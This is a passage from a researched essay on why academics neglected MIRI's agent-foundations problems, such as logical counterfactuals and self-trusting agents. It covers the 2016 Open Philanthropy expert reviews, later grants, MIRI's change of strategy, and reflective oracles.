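Jessica Taylor argues that researchers should drop the notion of logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and confirms that A outputs X. To say that it could have taken action Y instead, the robot seems to need a world where A outputs Y. Nobody has a good account of such worlds, and Taylor doubts that anyone could, since reasoning about them eventually leads to contradictions. She considers two alternatives to logical counterfactuals.

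One approach is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before a robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can compare "if I do X" with "if I do Y" without supposing anything it knows to be false. But this depends on who is reasoning, because an observer with more computing power may already know that the robot will do X, and then can't evaluate Y in the same way. Spurious proofs also remain a problem.

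Taylor prefers the other alternative, where the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, say B, and would have seen B when it looked. This world is consistent, but what the robot sees now depends on what it does later, so the usual order of cause and effect no longer holds.

Demski replied that a consistent world can still be the wrong one to consider. Suppose a robot has often chosen between a left path with a reward of 10 and a right path with a reward of 5. To evaluate going right, it imagines having code that would go right despite this experience. Worlds that produce such odd code may be odd in other ways, and the right path might have a reward of 100 in some of them. The robot might then go right because robots that go right tend to live in worlds with higher rewards. This resembles the evidential theorist's mistake of paying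 the researcher because paying is good news.

Taylor answered that it is stranger still to imagine a program built to find the best path choosing the worse one. Demski came to find her proposal more plausible but still expected his objection to defeat it. Another participant suggested changing the code as little as possible by adding one exception that makes the robot go right this time. Taylor accepted this as a version of her idea. Adding the exception doesn't settle whether a twin with the same original code would get it too, which is what logical counterfactuals were supposed to determine. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, had instead tried to give the concept a philosophical foundation.

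### A hard problem or a badly posed one?

The five-and-ten problem specifies the agent, its world and the right answer exactly, so researchers can prove whether a given design takes the ten. The general problem of logical counterfactuals is much less clear, because nobody has said what would make an answer correct. Experiments can't test an answer the way a randomized trial tests a causal claim, because no experiment can make a fixed program give an output it doesn't give. If two proposals disagree about how a near-copy of an agent would have acted, a referee has no agreed way to choose between them.

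Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who tests counterfactuals by comparing the performance of agents that use different ones has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which an agent inside the world has to do for itself. They accept that there may be no objectively correct counterfactuals, but reply that people still manage to take the $10 rather than the $5, and that nobody can fully explain how. This is a good reason to keep working on the subject, but it doesn't give a computer scientist a theorem to prove.

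Academics therefore probably neglected the problem more because its general form is badly posed than because the mathematics is difficult. It also matters that the strict form concerns only agents that are certain of their own algorithms. Kocurek's paper is the clearest follow-up by a newcomer, and he is a philosopher who favors causal decision theory.

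## What expert reviewers said in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on risks from advanced AI, was deciding whether to fund MIRI. It found MIRI's research hard to judge, so it commissioned computer scientists to review five results. Their reviews are useful here because a shortage of papers on a problem doesn't show what computer scientists think of it, or whether they have heard of it.

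### Five results and their readers

MIRI picked results from the previous 18 months that it thought noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, to see what an extra hire might contribute. Paul Christiano was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, so it also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with him.

One of the five was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, in which Fallenstein and Kumar had a proof assistant reason about its own logic. The other four were about logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues had written *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft. MIRI had not yet written up the last result, logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

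| Result | Outside reviews | Reviews by advisers or staff | Reviews made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-assistant paper | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 2 | None |
| Logical induction | None | 2 | None |

Eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, wrote seven reviews, so two of them may have worked together. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later headed Anthropic. Christiano reviewed logical induction with Daniel Dewey, who handled Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered.

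Open Philanthropy asked the professors about the papers' arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. It asked only the advisers whether the work would reduce the risks from AI. The professors' reviews are therefore evidence of how the papers looked as computer science, but not of whether the professors thought the work would reduce those risks.

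### Praise for the proof-assistant paper

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of the proof-assistant paper called its results "an important milestone". The reviewer knew of no earlier system in a general-purpose proof assistant that could reason about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, to any chosen depth.

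The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start a project like this immediately, because few people have both the mathematical logic and the software skills it requires. Universities could train a few more each year, but they mostly taught more fashionable topics. Someone with the right background could probably finish the work in well under a year.

Fallenstein and Kumar had also not tried their method on an actual program that updates itself, and apparently had not built a working proof checker inside the logic. The reviewer recommended a case study whose benefits would be clear to programmers who had never used a proof assistant. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, replied that Kumar was leading a follow-up but that shortcomings in the software had slowed it. He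 said the aim was to nudge researchers in program verification toward tools for systems that change themselves.

Two advisers doubted that this work would matter for safety. One thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb and use proofs only where they helped, so the Löbian obstacle would rarely come up. The other rated the paper "fairly typical" and suspected that a system could avoid the obstacle by judging its own reliability from experience, as people do.

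A paper on self-trust could pass academic refereeing and impress a specialist. The lack of follow-up may be partly because few people had the right skills, and few of them had any particular reason to choose this topic over others.

### Two papers on logical uncertainty

*Inductive Coherence* describes a program that gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability and keeps revising it. Each estimate eventually settles, and along the way the estimates respect certain logical relations between sentences. One professor found the paper clear and its theorems apparently correct, but had several objections:

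- Garrabrant and colleagues hadn't explained why these were the right logical relations to respect.
- The running time is double-exponential. If it grows as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, the fifth round takes about 4 billion steps and the sixth about 18 billion billion.
- Someone who has to act early can't tell how close the current estimate is to the final one. The professor suspected that no algorithm could work this out.
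- For a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, it is unclear what the final number means.
- There is no obvious way to include what a decision maker already believes.

This professor was working on bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limited computation, and found the general subject very interesting, but objected to how MIRI posed the problem. After looking quickly at two or three other MIRI papers, the professor wrote that these were smart people who "have no real computer science sensibilities". The professor wasn't excited by the problems in those papers either, but said to take this reaction with "a huge grain of salt", having not read them carefully.

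The other professor wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness.

*Asymptotic Convergence* is about predicting the results of computations when those results arrive later and later. The learner consults a list of forecasters and tries to match the best of them. One outside reviewer pointed out that this is trivially impossible in general. If the *n*th result arrives with a delay of *eⁿ* steps, the learner has seen only 13 results after a million steps. The paper therefore assumes that one of the forecasters is as good as possible, and proves that the learner's predictions eventually become as good as that forecaster's.

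The same reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem but thought the authors could repair them. The reviewer estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write up a correct proof in a month or two. The other outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student would need only a day or two. The first reviewer also found it close to "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power while studying a problem that exists only because computing power is limited.

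This reviewer also asked why the paper didn't use a standard method that averages forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares had a good answer, because the paper gives an example where this method fails. Suppose one toss of a fair coin settles a whole batch of 1,000 questions, and the learner sees the answers only when the batch is over. If the coin lands heads, the method counts that one toss as 1,000 separate successes for a forecaster who always says heads. It then gives heads a probability of almost 100% on the next toss, when the right probability is 50%.

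Soares conceded most of the other points, including nearly all of the second reviewer's comments, and Taylor published clarifications of the proof. Soares thought neither paper was compelling alone. MIRI cared about them because one respected logical relations and the other learned from observed patterns, and the simplest methods for doing each were incompatible. Attempts to combine the two abilities led to logical induction.

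### The overall verdict and Soares's predictions

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative". Open Philanthropy summarized the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the proof-assistant paper as a notable exception. It also reported that reviews of *Optimal Predictors* were very mixed.

The harshest comparison came from the discussion with the advisers, who judged the total output under review to be about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. Their impression was based on a handful of papers, and the professors did not contribute to it.

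Before the reviews, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict how the reviewers would react. The table gives Soares's probabilities for the outside reviewers.

| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-assistant paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strong praise |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative reviews |
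| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| "Grain of truth" paper, on agents that learn to predict one another | Not given | Not given | 40% or more | No review |

Soares predicted well how reviewers would receive the logical uncertainty papers, including some of their reasons. He expected reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to accept the mathematics, doubt that it was hard, and not quite see what problem it solved. His fear that some reviewers would dismiss the proof-assistant paper as impossible because of Gödel's theorems was too pessimistic. He was too optimistic about the proofs in *Asymptotic Convergence*, saying he would be quite surprised if anyone called that result incorrect.

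MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long discussions, whether or not the research had made progress. If so, the bad reviews are weak evidence about progress. But a group with poor results could have made the same prediction, so its accuracy doesn't show that the reviewers missed anything.

In an email that Soares reproduced, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to discount technical difficulty altogether. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, so that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought that wherever MIRI's proofs looked hard, its researchers were still confused about the subject. Important ideas often do look simple in hindsight, but this view gives a program committee no way to tell in advance which simple ideas matter.

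### Difficulty, fit and relevance

The reviewers admired the hardest of the three published papers and complained that the results in *Asymptotic Convergence* were too easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain their lack of interest. Some advisers did expect progress on the wider agenda to be difficult. Academics may find the agenda awkward to work on because the full problem looks too hard to finish, while the solvable versions look too easy to publish well.

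Several objections were about how the papers fitted existing fields. One professor compared *Inductive Coherence* to research from the 1960s on learning a language "in the limit", where a learner only has to be right eventually. The professor said computer scientists had largely replaced that approach with Leslie Valiant's model, which requires results to be probably approximately correct. MIRI's guarantees, which held only eventually, would have looked like a step backward to someone who knew this history. Other reviewers pointed to existing work on proof complexity and on learning from delayed feedback.

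Soares accepted that the fit was poor and said MIRI had intended it. Its researchers expected to contribute most where established methods didn't apply, by picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He thought a nonprofit should do this work partly because such problems are often "an awkward fit for academia". He also defended the slow algorithms. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is uncomputable, so he considered even a double-exponential algorithm progress. This is a fair defense of the research, but it also helps explain why academics would leave it alone. Since MIRI had looked for problems that universities weren't working on, it isn't surprising that university reviewers found them strange.

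The advisers mainly doubted the agenda's relevance. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* also distinguished good reasoning from safe reasoning. A system that misses a pattern can still be safe if it accurately estimates its own uncertainty. But a system could meet the paper's standard and still act with certainty on an unproved claim, as long as more computation would lead it to correct the mistake.

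This adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its options are. Soares thought such research was worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not run on formal logic. But he argued that rules of thumb approximate some ideal method, and that if the ideal method fails when it reasons about itself, the approximation probably will too.

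MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor then wrote a longer account of the motivation, which MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced. She distinguished the reasoning in an AI system that its designers understand from the further reasoning the system produces, which they don't understand by default. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo, for instance, understood its search and training methods. A theory of ideal reasoning applies most directly to the part designers understand, but one adviser doubted that they would understand much of how practical systems reason.

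### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Dewey published his own conclusions in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for its research on logical uncertainty, decision theory, self-trust and agents that are part of their world. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic.

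He thought there was about a 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build safe AI. His estimate would have been about 20% if there were little other safety research, but he expected other approaches to reduce the need for it.

Dewey knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. His main examples of such descriptions were Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, an idealized agent built on it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better examples of useful theory.

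Few AI researchers had become advocates of MIRI's work. Dewey thought this was partly because MIRI was outside universities and had an unusual style of writing. But the reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had found the proof-assistant paper impressive, which he wouldn't expect from people who were just dismissing an outsider.

He also noted that academics had taken up other topics from MIRI, including corrigibility and how to specify human values. Researchers at Berkeley were already publishing on both. MIRI's reputation can't fully explain why academics took up some of its topics and not others. The comparison isn't perfect, because Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, had made value alignment a central theme of his work, and no one of similar standing was promoting the neglected topics.

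Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI had made a major advance in decision theory, and he attributed its lack of support among philosophers to social and communication barriers. He relied on the opinions of a very small number of philosophers who had studied the work closely. In AI, the close readers he trusted were mostly unconvinced. His two judgments are consistent, since he relied on close readers in both fields, but each depends on a few people.

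Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when unsure, an idea he took largely from Christiano. This approach suited existing machine learning, and he thought that if it worked, a theory of ideal agents would have little left to contribute.

Commenters on Dewey's post questioned this comparison. One argued that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano answered that he was already writing it as code, which made it easier to criticize, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. A commenter also noted that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favored safety methods based on it. Another replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and moved away from it. This shows that Christiano understood the alternative, but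 the four advisers could still have shared a blind spot.

A commenter with four years in the field thought the reaction of AI researchers wasn't very informative, because they weren't aware of the problems MIRI worked on. This seems right for the many researchers who had never read a MIRI paper, so the reviews are more useful evidence than most researchers' lack of response.

Dewey still wanted somebody to do the research. Few others would fund it or work on it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether the research was more useful than it looked.

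### The reviews ten years later

Only five outside reviews are public, all from one funder in one year. None of the reviewed papers was about logical counterfactuals, cooperation between programs, incentives or imperfect recall. Because no paper on an adopted problem was reviewed, it is impossible to know whether the same professors would have liked one better. MIRI had also submitted the "grain of truth" paper, the only one it had written with publication and academic outreach in mind, but Open Philanthropy didn't include it in the review.

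Opinions of the logical uncertainty work improved after MIRI wrote up logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports a "very positive review" of it from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. The review was one reason for a larger grant, though on balance the advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of MIRI's research. As Soares had hoped, logical induction combines the abilities that the two weaker papers had treated separately. But the professors' main complaints also apply to it, because it is slow and its guarantees hold only eventually.

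The estimate that 20 people could start a project like the proof-assistant paper is out of date. AI agents wrote most of the Zürich group's computer-checked proofs about cooperating programs, so a shortage of skilled programmers is now a much smaller obstacle.

The doubt about relevance has grown because today's leading AI systems came out of deep learning. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on AI safety research, one commenter thought events had vindicated Amodei and Christiano's outlook. The 2014 paper on program cooperation credits another commenter with its main result. He called agent foundations "an extremely fun field" but didn't think it had much connection to the AI that companies are now developing, and he left it to others to decide whether it deserves funding.

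Ngo agreed that researchers had come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, but he didn't think this settled which research would make AI safe. He argued that physics and biology also looked too complicated for simple theories before Newton and Darwin, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one nobody understands yet. He also counted recent work on multi-agent game theory and causal graphs of agents as agent foundations, and thought its progress more impressive because it had received much less talent and money than research on language models.

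## Grants and institutional decisions

Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's research would make AI safer, but the funder recommended more than $14 million in grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020. Someone was therefore willing to fund the neglected problems. Donors may still have paid university researchers to work on some problems and only MIRI's own staff to work on others. The grant dates help to test this, because money that arrived after the first papers on a problem can't have started the research.

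### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

In 2016 MIRI's annual budget was about $2 million. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly because it had doubts about MIRI's research agenda. Part of that sum compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI's work to attract less money from traditional sources than most other safety research it might support.

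| Date | Amount | Purpose or basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | General support, despite strong reservations |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | General support, with the aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Research, a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support, in an amount set by a committee |

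The 2017 grant came to $1.25 million a year, most of what MIRI had been refused just a year earlier. The 2020 grant was the largest, though Open Philanthropy saw much the same basic pros and cons as before. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), a grant page from the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, gives a lower figure for that year, $6,243,750.

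Most of this money was for salaries at MIRI. A professor couldn't have applied for it to fund doctoral students working on tiling agents.

MIRI's spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to $5.4–7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising, and that MIRI would put any further money, ideally $5 million, into prizes for open technical questions. Such prizes could have paid outsiders to work on the neglected problems, but by 2018 MIRI was using its improved finances to hire engineers for its own new research.

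### MIRI's decision to publish less

In November 2018, *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. The new research involved writing software to test ideas about AI systems that people could understand and direct more easily than neural networks.

Soares gave several reasons for the policy. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and didn't help them much. An insight into how to aim an AI at a goal might also help someone build a more powerful one. MIRI's researchers said this worry inhibited them, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Soares expected MIRI to lose recruits, donations, scientific feedback and some collaboration with outsiders who cared about the same problems because of the policy.

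The policy also affected tiling. Soares said he had found a solution to the original version of the problem and a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." He wasn't putting much time into writing papers. MIRI also listed the paper as forthcoming in that year's fundraiser. University researchers couldn't check or extend the result without seeing it.

Soares also complained that he knew of no venue in AI for results whose main value is that they leave their authors less confused. Such results usually sound obvious once stated, so it is hard to make them look impressive. He apologized for having written academic papers that poorly explained what had confused him. More money wouldn't have solved the publishing problem, because a well-paid researcher would still have had nowhere to send such a paper.

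MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy probably shrank an already small literature, but it can't explain the early neglect. MIRI had published its first papers on tiling, its 2014 agenda and its account of logical counterfactuals several years before the policy, and academics had started publishing on corrigibility in the same period. MIRI also continued to work on agent foundations after 2018 and released some of the results, including *Embedded Agency*.

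### MIRI's turn to policy

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push behind the new projects had "largely failed". Over the next two years, MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it. It also stopped publishing its newsletter in July 2022 and resumed with the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought researchers were very unlikely to learn how to control smarter-than-human AI in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward it. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AI with human-level general abilities was nine years away. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better suited to research than to public communication in the longer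 term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theory for regulators and AI companies.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results soon enough. According to MIRI, its leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, before deciding to part ways.

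MIRI, the largest employer of people working on the neglected problems, gave up on them because it no longer expected the work to succeed in time. It wasn't short of money. MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

### University grants for cooperation and incentives

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, lists twelve grants up to December 2024, all to university researchers. The table sorts them by subject.

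| Subject | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and game theory for advanced AI agents | Conitzer, for FOCAL (Carnegie Mellon) | $500,000 |
| Intentions, and judgments about who helped or hindered | Halpern (Cornell), $123,682; Gerstenberg and Sadigh (Stanford), $500,000 | $623,682 |
| Commitments by a leading player | Gerstgrasser and Parkes (Harvard) | $140,000 |
| How learning agents come to cooperate | Foerster and Schroeder de Witt (Oxford); Khan (University College London); Barfuss (Bonn) | £176,370 and €172,000 |
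| Measuring cooperation, including among language models | Hadfield-Menell (MIT); Jaques and Levine (Washington and Berkeley); Chakraborty and Wellman (Michigan); Kleiman-Weiner (Washington) | $1,225,173 |
| Combining the values of several people | Procaccia (Harvard) | $233,264 |
| Tiling agents, logical counterfactuals or reflective stability | None | $0 |

The table only partly supports the funding explanation. The neglected problems got nothing, but most of the money didn't go to the adopted problems either. FOCAL, the only recipient whose grant covers the theory behind programs that read each other and agents that forget, received less than a fifth of the dollar total.

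FOCAL's grant runs from 2021 to 2025, and Conitzer's research on these subjects is older. He published on the Sleeping Beauty problem in 2015 and on designing the identities of AI systems in 2019. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several of his earlier papers on cooperation:

- In 2011, he and Tuomas Sandholm wrote about donors who make their gifts depend on what others give, as the two charitable funds do in the example of programs that read each other.
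- In 2015, he and Catherine Moon studied players who hear about a defection through a social network and then punish it. In their experiments, a gradual change in conditions could make cooperation collapse suddenly from everyone to no one.
- In 2017 and 2018, he and Yuan Deng studied players who take turns giving up some of their options, like countries scrapping warheads. They found that it is generally hard to compute whether the players can reach a good outcome this way.

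Oesterheld's program that simulates its opponent also dates from 2018, so the grant expanded research that Conitzer and Oesterheld had already begun. It paid for a laboratory, FOCAL, which also runs workshops, online seminars and visitor programs that can bring in newcomers. FOCAL's papers on the complexity of games with forgetful players appeared after the grant, but it isn't clear how many of them Conitzer's group would have written without it. The foundation's grant comes to only $100,000 to $125,000 a year, but FOCAL also has support from Polaris Ventures, a private foundation.

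Joseph Halpern's grant, which runs from 2023 to 2025, funds work on defining intention and on ways for agents to signal what they intend. He presented his work with Yoram Moses on counterfactuals 25 years before the grant, and his work on games with costly computation also predates it. The foundation's money therefore doesn't explain his interest in bounded rationality or his solution for the sender that shouldn't send.

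The influence of funding is less clear in Max Kleiman-Weiner's case. His grant of $293,574 began in 2024, before he and Swadesh Sistla published their experiments with language models that read each other's programs. But it was for studying how norms of cooperation emerge among AI agents, especially through communication, and its description doesn't mention reading code. The grant may have helped pay for a group that chose the topic for its own reasons.

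The largest university grants went to research on incentives. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and gave the University of California, Berkeley about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell. Russell's group had already released its general model of a robot that learns a human's goals, so the Berkeley grant didn't start this work, but it arrived near the beginning. Funding is therefore a more plausible reason for the fast growth of research on incentives than for the adoption of imperfect recall, which game theorists had studied for decades.

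### Money for agents that trust their successors

A few donors paid for work on the neglected problems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers through a peer-reviewed competition, the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Elon Musk had pledged $10 million for the wider program, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

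Ramana Kumar, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, was recommended for a grant of $36,750, or about 0.6% of the total. He was to build a toy agent that could reason about its own modifications, and so encourage programmers of proof assistants to support this kind of reasoning. Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), the institute's page on the project, lists only a series of talks and a workshop hosted by MIRI under its activities.

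The project followed the proof-assistant paper that impressed its outside reviewer in 2016. Kumar wanted to prove a theorem about an agent in Botworld, a simulated world. The agent would approve its successors through model polymorphism, the paper's method for verifying systems that replace themselves. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, reports that Kumar considered the proof a massive undertaking. His team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a proof and a prototype would take. By then Kumar worked at DeepMind.

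The same competition also funded IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, to study self-improving systems that don't rely on proofs. IDSIA's proposal gave Löb's theorem as a reason to avoid proofs, since agents that rely on them progressively lose trust in their successors, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The proposed systems would make small, reversible changes and keep the ones that worked well in practice.

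After MIRI's team broke up, Demski had to find his own funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he described tiling as his main research program and said he had not yet secured a grant. His later request on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, shows how little money was available:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major donor to work on existential risk, gave him $10,000 early on but then rejected his full application.
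- The Long-Term Future Fund, a similar donor, had not given him a definite answer when he wrote the request.
- Small donors were giving about $2,000 a month.
- One private donor was expected to give about $100,000, although arranging the transfer took around six months.

Demski asked for $144,000 for a year, including health insurance. That is more than the Cooperative AI Foundation's average yearly payment to FOCAL, which suggests that grants to universities fund more work per dollar when the university already pays the professor.

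Demski also mentored four people through AI Safety Camp in early 2025, on a project that asked for ten hours a week. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, he wasn't paid for the mentoring. The four helped him improve the paper that became *Understanding Trust*, so the program brought newcomers to the problem. Demski thinks few people work on tiling partly because they expect very powerful AI soon, while abstract research of this kind often takes decades to become useful.

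The grants for tiling did not lead more academics to continue the work, but they are weak evidence of whether funding could have done so. Kumar's grant was small, and both he and Demski were already working on the problem. None of these grants paid an established computer science professor to run a group on tiling for several years. A grant like FOCAL's might have produced more papers if a professor had wanted to apply for it.

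A 2023 contest supported by the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that prize money can attract newcomers to a problem when there is an agreed standard for judging entries. Teams competed to build AI agents that cooperate well with unfamiliar partners, and the organizers could test the entries with existing software. The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams with a prize pool of only $10,000. Judges of a prize for logical counterfactuals would have no agreed standard.

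### Government money for alignment theory

Governments have recently begun to fund mathematical research on AI safety. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) sets out the interest of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in this work. It cites research on certifying neural networks and on automated theorem proving, as well as "davidad's bold plan for alignment", a discussion of a proposal by David Dalrymple. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, which started with £59 million, aims to have AI systems produce proofs that their actions are safe according to a mathematical model of the world. These proofs are about the effects of an AI's actions, so the system doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound.

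Some people close to agent foundations saw ARIA's new funding for mathematical AI research as an opportunity. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that had been supporting work on infra-Bayesianism, welcomed the funding. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can learn about a world too complicated for it to model exactly.

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research at universities and elsewhere. It invited proposals in areas including computational complexity, game theory and learning theory. These fields have their own conferences and referees, so a professor can apply without learning MIRI's vocabulary. A researcher interested in tiling could also apply, for example with a theorem about how far a weak checker can trust a stronger system. But she would first have to turn the problem into a question that specialists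 in one of those fields recognize as part of their field.

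## The same mathematics accepted for one problem and not for another

MIRI's researchers sometimes used their mathematics to answer questions that specialists already had. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, called Löb's theorem and reflective oracles "strange tools to use in game theory" but noted that each had answered a question there. Both tools are also relevant to self-trust, but few academics adopted them for that problem. Comparing the two uses holds the difficulty of the mathematics roughly constant.

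### Löb's theorem as a help and as an obstacle

Löb's theorem lets two proof-searching programs cooperate, but it also stops a proof-based agent from trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. Two Berkeley computer scientists took up the cooperation problem, as did the Zürich group in 2026. Ahrenbach, with one preprint, is the clearest newcomer to the self-trust problem.

The gap in academic adoption between the two problems isn't large, and it would have looked smaller before November 2026. But anyone who has learned Löb's theorem to study cooperation already has the main tool for the other problem, so the difficulty of the logic can't be the only reason people stayed away from it.

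An exchange from the 2016 reviews suggests another reason the two problems were received differently. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers proposed an easier way around the obstacle, which was to keep adding assumptions until an agent could approve successors to any chosen depth. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense but thought it missed the underlying problem. MIRI didn't plan to run such agents and was studying the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning. A game theorist who proves that two programs cooperate has solved the problem, but someone who gets a million generations of successors past the obstacle may not have solved the one MIRI was studying.

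### A program that does the opposite of what its oracle predicts

In game theory, a theorist describing a game has to list the players, as if they were a special kind of object. Fallenstein and Taylor of MIRI and Christiano of Berkeley objected to this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). They developed reflective oracles because they wanted agents that could treat other players as an ordinary part of their surroundings, like rocks or clouds.

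The difficulty appears in Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each can predict the other's choice, there is no consistent outcome, because the loser would always have chosen differently. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither finishes.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program and a number *p* and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle. The rules are:

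- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *a*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*.

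- If 1 − *a* were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then *a* would be 1 and the program would never output 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − *a* were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then *a* would be 0 and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction.
- So 1 − *a* is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

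If the program queried the oracle about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle would, by the same argument, answer yes 30% of the time. The program can't make the oracle wrong, because the oracle gives a definite answer only when that answer is consistent with what the program does.

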